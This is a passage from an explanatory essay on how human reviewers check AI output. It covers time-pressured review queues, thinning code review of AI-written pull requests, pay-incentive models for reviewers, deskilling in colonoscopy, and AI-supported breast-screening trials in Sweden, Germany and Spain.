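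This result may differ from the mammography result because the advice was easier to check. A mark on a blood vessel shows an expert exactly where to look, while a BI-RADS category sums up a judgement about the whole scan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. This fits the court experiment described earlier, in which the assistant quoted the passage behind each recommendation and students caught most of its mistakes.

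*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a study in real clinics, found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the result would be the same if they had ignored the chatbot entirely, so it is weak evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes.

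### Four hundred cases in one shift

Time pressure probably makes these problems worse. Suppose a full check takes five minutes. In a 480-minute shift, one reviewer can check 96 cases if she takes no breaks. If 400 are waiting, she can spend 1.2 minutes on each, or check 96 fully and approve the other 304 unread.

If she chooses the 96 cases at random, on average 76% of the AI's errors will be in cases she never opens, so even a perfect reviewer would catch only 24%. If a full check catches 80% of errors, she would catch about 19% overall.

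Whether she would do better by hurrying through all 400 depends on how quickly she finds errors. Suppose that in each minute of checking she has the same chance of finding an error she hasn't yet found, and that five minutes is enough to find 80%. In 1.2 minutes she would then find about 32%, which is better than 19%. But suppose she spends the first minute opening the file and working out what the case is about, and still finds 80% in five minutes overall. In 1.2 minutes she would then have only 12 seconds to look for errors, and would find about 8%.

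Fully checking every case would take 2,000 minutes, or just over four shifts. An organisation that employs one reviewer for this queue has in effect decided to leave most of the AI's errors uncorrected, even if its policy requires human review of every case. Choosing which cases to check can raise the 24% limit only if it finds more errors than random selection would.

Rare errors are a problem even when the workload is manageable. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who fully checks 96 cases per shift will come across about one error per shift. If it errs in 0.1%, she will come across about one every ten shifts and spend the rest of her time confirming that nothing is wrong.

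### Code review when output doubles

Software companies' records show in unusual detail what happens when there is more work than reviewers can check. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

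The company succeeded in raising monthly pull requests per active developer from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
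| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. By these shares, people commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. That growth was roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The attention each reviewer could give seems to have stayed much the same, and the company merged the additional code with less attention from reviewers.

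A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, so an approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness. Review became lighter for all code, and reviewers didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

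*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of non-AI pull requests that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%, while the typical share for those with traceable AI use was about 8 points lower. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among operators of fleets of AI agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout.

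In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. This may be partly because developers give agents simple, well-defined tasks that need little review.

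### What a flat revert rate can hide

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (pull requests that cancel earlier ones) declined slightly, and the share that the company merged stayed roughly flat. Reverts might have become more common if thinner review had let through many more serious mistakes. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository.

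These results are real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality within ten months. They also fit a more favourable explanation, that the old reviews caught few serious defects or that the automated reviewers now catch them instead.

But a revert happens only if someone notices a defect and chooses to undo the change. Developers may fix a problem with a further change instead, and a security hole or a confusing design may go unnoticed for years. A hypothetical example shows how review could get worse without any change in the revert rate. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 40 defects:

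- Before, reviewers catch 20 of the defects and 20 get through. Developers later notice and revert half of those, which makes 10 reverts.
- After, reviewers catch only 10 and 30 get through. Because fewer people now know the code, developers notice and revert only a third of those, which again makes 10 reverts.

The revert rate is about 1% both times, but the number of defects left in the program has doubled from 10 to 20.

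The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts made up a smaller share of pull requests even though customers may have encountered more broken changes. Bug fixes rose faster still, by a factor of 2.6, but without records linking each fix to its cause, the researchers couldn't tell whether the defects were old or had been introduced by AI. To find out, the company would need experienced engineers to look for defects in a random sample of merged changes from before and after.

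### When a high approval rate is right

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. A user who approves nearly every request may be judging them correctly, even if she appears not to be checking them. If 99% of the requests are sound, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and a user who refused many more than 1% would mostly be refusing sound requests.

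Like the override rate, the approval rate can't be used to tell a careful user from a careless one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsound. A careful user refuses 8 of the unsound ones and, by mistake, 5 of the sound ones. A careless user refuses 13 at random. Both approve 98.7% of requests, but the careful user catches 80% of the unsound ones, while the careless user catches about 1% on average.

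The users differ in their catch rate, which an employer could measure with seeded errors. It could plant 20 unsound requests over a few weeks and use software to block any that the user approves. The careful user would refuse about 16. If a user approved all 20, the employer could be 95% confident that her true catch rate on requests like these was below about 14%.

Response times are easier to collect but are a weaker sign of whether people are checking. A reviewer who approves a 40-line command in half a second can't have read it, but a one-minute response doesn't show that they did, because they may have been doing something else.

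The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss warnings. Doctors who see many needless alerts about drug interactions may start to ignore the useful ones, but a high dismissal rate is correct if most of the alerts are needless. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, experts judged 1,000 pieces of advice that a language model gave with its most serious alerts. They rated 918 as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore rejected at least 190 pieces of advice that the experts had not rated unsafe or inappropriate, even if they also rejected all 42 that the experts had.

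The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Some of the decisions were probably better than they looked, because clinicians may have known things about their patients that weren't in the records. But the main problem was that clinicians didn't use good advice, the opposite of what happened with the mammograms.

Unhelpful alerts may be part of the reason. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, found that clinicians ignored many useful recommendations and reported losing confidence in the tool after it gave responses that didn't fit the case. A false alarm that a clinician correctly dismisses can still do harm if it makes her less likely to act on the next alert.

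## Why more reliable AI can weaken its reviewers

Users can stop paying attention to a tool that is nearly always right, because checking its work rarely reveals an error. Too many false alarms can have the same effect. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before people had to review AI output.

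Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. According to Bainbridge, the rest includes the hardest moments. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but their skill has faded because they have been watching the plant instead of running it. When they overshoot a setting, they can't easily tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault. They also lack up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for this, but there is no time to do so in an emergency.

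Monitoring is no easier, because operators have to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge also noticed that the people monitoring the first automated plants had learned the job by doing it manually, and that their successors would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

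Her paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't distinguish between several problems. Reviewers may check less because checking isn't worth the effort, because they overrate the AI, or because they have lost the ability to check. Each cause has a different kind of evidence behind it and needs a different kind of remedy.

### Paying people to check

Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the cost of paying people to stay vigilant rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

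A small model shows where it comes from. Suppose a reviewer chooses how much effort, *x*, to put into each case, from 0 to 1. Effort *x* catches a share *x* of the AI's errors and costs her the equivalent of *x*²/2 dollars, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. She earns *R* dollars for every output that turns out to be correct. An output is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, which has probability *e*(1 − *x*). Her average gain per case is therefore

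*R*(1 − *e*(1 − *x*)) − *x*²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate *R* × *e* and her cost at the rate *x*. She stops where the two are equal:

*x* = *R* × *e*

To get the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the employer has to pay her $5 per correct output when the AI errs in 10% of cases, $50 when it errs in 1%, and $500 when it errs in 0.1%. Her effort costs her 12.5 cents at each error rate. She would collect nearly all of the money without checking anything. At an error rate of 0.1%, she earns an average of $499.50 per case if she approves everything and $499.75 if she catches half of the errors.

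Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*e*. Random spot checks don't help, because an employer who checks a tenth of the outputs has to pay ten times as much for each one that passes. They also prove that under any other rule based only on accuracy, the payment must still grow without limit as *e* approaches zero, though their lower bound then grows only with the logarithm of 1/*e*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*e* grows a hundredfold and its logarithm threefold.

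The general proof covers a single payment rule that has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate could tailor the rule to it, for example by offering about $824, at an error rate of 0.1%, for each batch of 1,000 cases that has no errors after review. In the simple model, the reviewer would again catch half of the errors, for an expected payment of only about 50 cents per case. But the employer would have to redo the review to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and a reviewer who worked exactly as hard as planned would get nothing about 39% of the time.

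Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't fall below zero. A fine of $500 for each error would give the reviewer the same incentive as a reward of $500 for each correct output, and would cost her only 25 cents per case on average, but someone who earns well under a dollar per case can't pay a $500 fine. Professional liability works a little like such a fine, and it may also lead reviewers to make needless changes out of fear.

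Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm might rationally delay adopting a better AI, let it run unchecked, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. They also think firms benefit when an AI's weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases, and all of its errors fall in a recognisable 5% of cases. It then errs in 20% of those, so paying the reviewer $2.50 per correct output there is enough to make her catch half of the errors, and she can ignore the other 95% of cases. The employer pays an average of about 11 cents per case instead of about $50.

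### Planting errors so that checking pays

Yin and colleagues propose paying for something other than accuracy. The employer plants errors in a share *s* of cases and pays a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer catches. Her expected bonus is *s* × *b* × *x* per case, so she now stops at

*x* = *s* × *b*

If a reviewer earns a bonus for each planted error she catches, the AI's error rate no longer affects her incentive to check. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a bonus of $10, she catches half of all errors, real or planted, and earns an expected 25 cents per case. Planting errors in 1% of cases and paying $50 has the same effect at the same expected cost. Testers already use planted errors to measure catch rates, and those errors could also give reviewers a reason to look.

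The team tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% and 70%, respectively. However, the team simulated the reviewers and used the formula to set their effort. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as expected, so it tolerates some wrong assumptions. The results don't show how real people would respond to the scheme.

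Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell a planted error from an ordinary case before they check. The AI's own past mistakes work best, but a more reliable AI makes fewer of them. An employer can alter correct outputs to create as many errors as it needs, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues argue that this risk matters less in work such as proofreading, where finding an error takes far more effort than fixing it.

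If the reviewer can recognise some planted errors at a glance, she has less incentive to check the other cases, and her catch rate on planted errors overstates her catch rate on real ones. Suppose she recognises half of the planted errors this way and collects the bonus for all of those. Only about 2.6% of the remaining cases contain a planted error, so her effort on them falls from 0.5 to about 0.26. The employer would see her catch about 63% of planted errors, but she would catch only about 26% of real ones.

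Planted errors can also end up in the final results. In data labelling, the employer can drop the planted cases from the results, as Yin and colleagues do. A hospital would need software that restores the right output whatever the reviewer did. Suppose an AI errs in 0.1% of 1,000 cases, and 50 more errors are planted among them. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would catch, on average, half of one real error and miss 25 planted ones. If the software failed to remove 2% of those 25, the scheme would let through as many errors as it prevented.

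The reviewer in the model never spoils a correct output, either. A real reviewer who earns $10 for each planted error she catches, and loses nothing for a needless change, has good reason to change anything she doubts. A reviewer who catches half the errors of an AI that errs in 0.1% of cases does more harm than good if she spoils more than about one correct output in 2,000. Bainbridge raised a related objection in 1983. She thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. An employer could discourage needless changes by also including cases it knows to be correct and deducting pay when the reviewer changes them.

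### Can professional duty replace pay?

So far the reviewer has cared only about money and effort. Doctors and lawyers usually also care what happens to the patient or client, but in the model this concern, like pay, motivates less checking as errors become rarer. A doctor who would put in $50 worth of effort to spare a patient an error behaves as if *R* were 50. She catches half of the errors when the AI errs in 1% of cases, but only 5% when it errs in 0.1%.

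A radiologist who reads every scan in full because she sees it as her professional duty, not just to catch errors, has a reason to check that doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong. How well such habits survive years of working with near-perfect AI is an empirical question. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but presents no test of this claim.

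Even a reviewer with the right motives may miss rare errors, as the radiologists in the breast-screening experiment did.

### Overrating and underrating the AI

The reviewer in the pay model knows the AI's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when a reviewer misjudges it. In its model, a worker sets up a project, an AI attempts it, and the worker then decides how long to spend checking and correcting the result. She wants as many successful projects as possible in a fixed number of hours, so spending more time on one project leaves less for the others.

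The table applies their equations to an invented case. Each project takes 90 minutes to set up. Every ten minutes of checking corrects 63% of the remaining errors. Without AI, the worker spends that time doing the work herself.

| In a 40-hour week (rounded) | Minutes per project after setup | Projects | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| AI errs in 30%, worker knows this | 12 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
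| AI errs in 30%, worker believes 55% | 19 | 22.1 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| AI errs in 30%, worker believes 10% | 0 | 26.7 | 18.7 | 8.0 |

The worker who thinks the AI errs in only 10% of cases stops checking its work. She finishes more projects than anyone else but gets fewer right than she would without AI.

A better AI can reduce the number of projects an overconfident worker gets right. If the same worker had an AI that errs in 50% of cases, and were equally overconfident in the model's terms, she would put its error rate at about 27%. She would still spend about 11 minutes checking each project, and about 19.8 would be right. Lowering the AI's error rate to 30% reduces that number to 18.7. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox, and they prove that it can happen only when people overrate the AI. If people judge the AI correctly, improving it never reduces the number of successes, and if they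 underrate it, the number still grows, but more slowly.

Qi and Wang measure success by the number of projects that turn out right, which isn't the same as reliability. Even the worker who judges the AI correctly gets 8.9% of projects wrong with it, compared with 8.0% without it, because she gets more projects right in total by doing more of them with less care. In the table, underrating the AI barely reduces the number of projects that turn out right, and it halves the number that turn out wrong. But that is partly because Qi and Wang's worker, like Yin's, never spoils a correct output. The radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight did lose accuracy as a result.

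Qi and Wang doubt that workers will learn the AI's true error rate from experience, because AI performance varies from task to task, new models arrive every few months, and people often find out whether the AI was right only when they followed its advice. They cite a randomised experiment from 2025 in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. The tools of the time made them 19% slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed that they had saved time. Employers can make the problem worse by judging staff on how much they use AI.

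### Losing the skill to work without AI

Some recent evidence from medicine supports Bainbridge's warning about fading skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI software at the end of 2021 to spot polyps in the bowel. The clinics had the software on for some days and off for others. The team compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, while doctors got used to the software.

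The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

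Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). It fell at all four clinics, and the drop remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Scimex quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, calling it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

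But the study is a before-and-after comparison with no control group of clinics that went without AI. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The team had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the scope, which is when they look for growths. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after unusually good months.

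Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI in the second period. She thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment. She also notes that the clinics' overall detection rate of about 26% was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

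Another reason for caution is that detection with AI in the second period was also lower than detection without AI in the first, although that difference could be chance. Both rates would fall if the new patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors had become less careful whether or not the software was on. The study can't separate these explanations. There was no sign of a decline in detection of the more dangerous growths, as doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods.

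Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may have changed their effort or habits rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the idea that the doctors' skills drifted for other reasons, because such experienced people were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have destroyed decades of skill in that time. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for polyps. A change in effort or habit might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

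Bainbridge's worry about the next generation remains unresolved, because every doctor in the study learned to find adenomas without AI. The child-welfare staff who did not follow the incorrect risk scores had also learned their job without the scoring software. People who train with such software from the start may never acquire these skills at all.

### When a better AI leaves more errors

A large enough improvement in the AI can outweigh weaker review. With an error rate *e* of 10% and a catch rate *c* of 80%, 20 errors per 1,000 outputs remain after review, leaving aside false overrides. If *e* falls to 1%, 10 remain even if the reviewer approves everything unread. By the formula for errors after review, an unreviewed AI leaves fewer errors than its reviewed predecessor whenever its error rate is below the predecessor's *e*(1 − *c*), which is 2% in this example.

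It can fail for moderate ones. Suppose the reviewer in the pay model earns a fixed $8 per correct output, so her catch rate is always eight times the AI's error rate.

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Errors left per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 7.5% | 60% | 30 |
| 5% | 40% | 30 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 20 |
| 1% | 8% | about 9 |

In this model, a more accurate AI leaves more errors in the final results exactly when the reviewers' old and new catch rates add up to more than 100%. Organisations with careful reviewers therefore have the most to lose. If reviewers initially catch 80% of errors, halving the AI's errors leaves 50% more of them in the final results, which improve only once the AI makes less than a quarter of its original errors. If reviewers initially catch less than half, any improvement in the AI helps.

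The reviewer may be right to check less when the AI improves. Suppose that each missed error really does cost $8. At an AI error rate of 10%, missed errors cost $160 per 1,000 outputs and her effort costs $320, for a total of $480. At 5%, missed errors cost $240 and her effort costs only $80, for a total of $320. If all these costs count equally, she was right to check less. But the patients bear the extra errors, and the savings go to the reviewer or her employer.

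The change can also be sudden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In this model, tiny differences in workers' ability to check can lead to completely different choices, even if nobody is biased.

For example, suppose a worker gets 75% of tasks right alone and is so poor at checking AI output that checking isn't worth the effort. Doing a task herself takes 2 units of effort, and a right result is worth 14 units more to her than a wrong one. If the AI gets 50% right, the extra errors from using it would lose her an average of 3.5 units per task, so she does the work herself. Once the AI passes about 61%, the loss falls below the 2 units of effort she would save, so she gives it every task. Her accuracy drops at once from 75% to 61% and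 doesn't recover until the AI's reaches 75%. A colleague who is good at checking would use the same AI and get better results than before.

The comparison is even harder for skill, because it depends on how often people have to work without AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 points. If using AI also lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when they work without it, a clinic has to use AI in more than 43% of examinations to gain overall. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in such trials had already become worse at working without AI. If their unaided rate had fallen by the full 6 points, the real gain from AI is only 2 points, and the clinic has to use it in more than 75% of examinations to gain overall. In the Polish clinics, detection was lower than before even with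 AI. If AI caused all of that decline, using it more often would have reduced the loss but not eliminated it.

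## Which ways of organising review reduce errors

A reviewer who checks everything spends most of her time on outputs that are already right, and more of it as the AI improves. Telling her to concentrate won't change that, but her employer can change which cases she sees, when she sees the AI's answer and what evidence comes with it. Each change affects what share of errors she catches, how often she overrides correct outputs and how long review takes, and improving one can easily make another worse.

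### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

In selective review, a person checks only some cases, usually those where the AI's confidence score falls below a threshold, as in the audits of medical records described earlier. Suppose an organisation can pay for 10,000 minutes of review. Its AI gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, and 140 of those errors are among the 1,000 cases with the lowest scores.

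| | One minute on every case | Ten minutes on the 1,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 70% |
| False-override rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| AI errors removed | 60 | 98 |
| New errors added | 49 | about 17 |
| Errors left | 189 | about 119 |

The example assumes that a reviewer who studies a case for ten minutes also makes more needless changes to it. Seeing only 860 correct outputs instead of 9,800 limits the damage.

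Choosing which cases to review matters more than giving reviewers extra time. If the organisation hired ten times as many reviewers and gave every case ten minutes, the reviewers would remove 140 errors and add 196, leaving 256, which is more than with no review. Reviewers with these rates add more errors than they remove when the AI errs in fewer than about 2.8% of the cases they review. The AI errs in 14% of the uncertain cases but only about 0.7% of the others.

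Selective review therefore works only if low-scoring cases are more likely to contain errors. If only 43 of the 200 errors were among the 1,000 uncertain cases, spending ten minutes on each of those cases would do no better than spending one minute on every case. If the scores were unrelated to errors, about 20 errors would be among the uncertain cases, and review would leave about 206 errors in total.

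### Errors that the AI makes confidently

In the example, 60 errors are among the 9,000 cases that nobody reviews. A higher threshold would send some of these errors to a reviewer, along with many correct outputs that she could wrongly change. Some errors also don't affect the confidence score. If hospital software never received the page that lists a patient's allergy, its confidence score for a prescription may be as high as it would be with the full record.

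*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows that a threshold can achieve little when confidence scores are poor. The researchers put each question to the model 20 times, averaged its stated confidence and adjusted the average using its accuracy on other questions. Even so, their rules left 93% to 99% of questions to the AI, which helps explain the gain of only 0.4 points described earlier.

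The kind of case may be a better guide than the score when deciding whether to rely on a person or the AI. In one set of questions about hidden agendas, people tended to recognise social manipulation, while the AI recognised technical threats. The researchers noticed this pattern in results they already had, so a rule based on it would need testing on new data.

They also tried sending people parts of a question. The AI split each question into about nine parts and gave people the ones on which it was less than 80% confident, about a fifth of them. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science. It didn't change on spotting deception, because the AI asked about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and nobody had to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The test covered only 122 questions,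 so the individual figures are rough.

An organisation can also select cases by the harm an error would do. A 0.5% chance of an error that does 100 units of harm is worse, on average, than a 14% chance of one that does a single unit. The organisation should check a random sample of the confident cases too, mainly to find out whether its threshold still works. In the invented example, a sample of 300 would contain about two errors on average. If a later sample contained ten, the organisation would know that the threshold had stopped working.

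### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest tests of selective review come from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish and German programmes, and nearly all the women are healthy. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The score measures how suspicious a scan looks rather than how unsure the AI is, but, like an uncertainty score, it determines which scans get more of the radiologists' time.

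*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one.

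| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In one trial, radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers, compared with 262 for those without it. They did 44% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false positives. Fewer readings alone are unlikely to explain the extra cancers, so the AI's marks on the scans probably account for much of the gain. The trial can't confirm this because the AI both reduced the number of readings and marked the scans for the same women.

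The evidence on interval cancers is weaker, because the difference between 1.55 and 1.76 could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading and narrowly succeeded, since the upper end of the 95% range was 18% higher.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Chance may also have put more cancers in one group. The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% includes every extra cancer found, even any that didn't need treatment.

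A threshold can also miss interval cancers, which matter most for this measure. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model that uses the same ten-point scale. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women with an interval cancer would have had only one reader with either version. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, in which case a second reader wouldn't have helped.

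### Breast screening in Germany

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI-supported software for that woman. The researchers compared women for whom at least one radiologist used the software with women for whom neither did.

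The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", which showed an alert if the radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the comparison group contained more suspicious cases than it should have. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and radiologists using AI recalled more women, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed such a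 correction.

### Has anyone tested screening without a reader?

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI study, and two did in PRAIM. Neither study measured the AI's accuracy on its own, so neither shows whether the radiologists improved on it. AJMC, a publisher of health-care news, quotes Gommers's cautious conclusion that the results might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

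Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, rather than the actual 17.6%. In the AI group, radiologists had found only 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with that tag.

But the "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. In the comparison group, the AI had classified 107,164 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, 1.8 times the rate among the tagged mammograms. The difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software. It could also be because radiologists look less closely at scans marked "normal", in which case the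 AI missed more than the 20 cancers counted.

A Spanish trial went further by letting AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose mammograms went through both this procedure and standard double reading. The partly automated procedure cut radiologists' workload by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading. But its recall rate was 15% higher, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. Because every woman also had the standard reading, the trial can't show what would happen to women checked only by the AI.

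### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The PRAIM safety net showed radiologists an alert only after they had reached their own judgement. This order prevents a wrong suggestion from influencing their initial reading and gives them an independent opinion to compare with the AI's.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancer. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the AI group, so the alerts helped find missed cancers with relatively few false alarms. They also take time to review, because the radiologist still has to read the whole mammogram. Mammograms that triggered the safety net took a median of 99 seconds.

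Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. If just 2% of them marked a real cancer, radiologists dismissed about 23 cancers that the AI had pointed out. In the experiment with qualitative recommendations, people gave the AI's advice less weight when they were more confident in their first opinion, so deciding first may make them more likely to dismiss correct alerts. Deciding first should therefore help most where people tend to copy the AI and least where they already ignore it.

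Software can also use other methods to force people to think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two co-authors tested three such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, with 199 participants. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the answer and an explanation simply appeared. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its review software by asking reviewers which version they prefer might well choose a less effective one.

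Like any warning to be more suspicious, such prompts may also raise the false-override rate. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, also object that the prompts assume people know when a question is beyond them. A lawyer, for example, may feel comfortable with an econometrics question that she can't really judge.

Yang and Ma propose that the AI adapt its warnings to a profile of the user's expertise. When given the profile of a computing specialist, the models they tested warned the user on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal questions. The warnings matched the profile, but no people took part, so the test provides no evidence that the warnings would improve decisions.

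### Explanations, evidence and time

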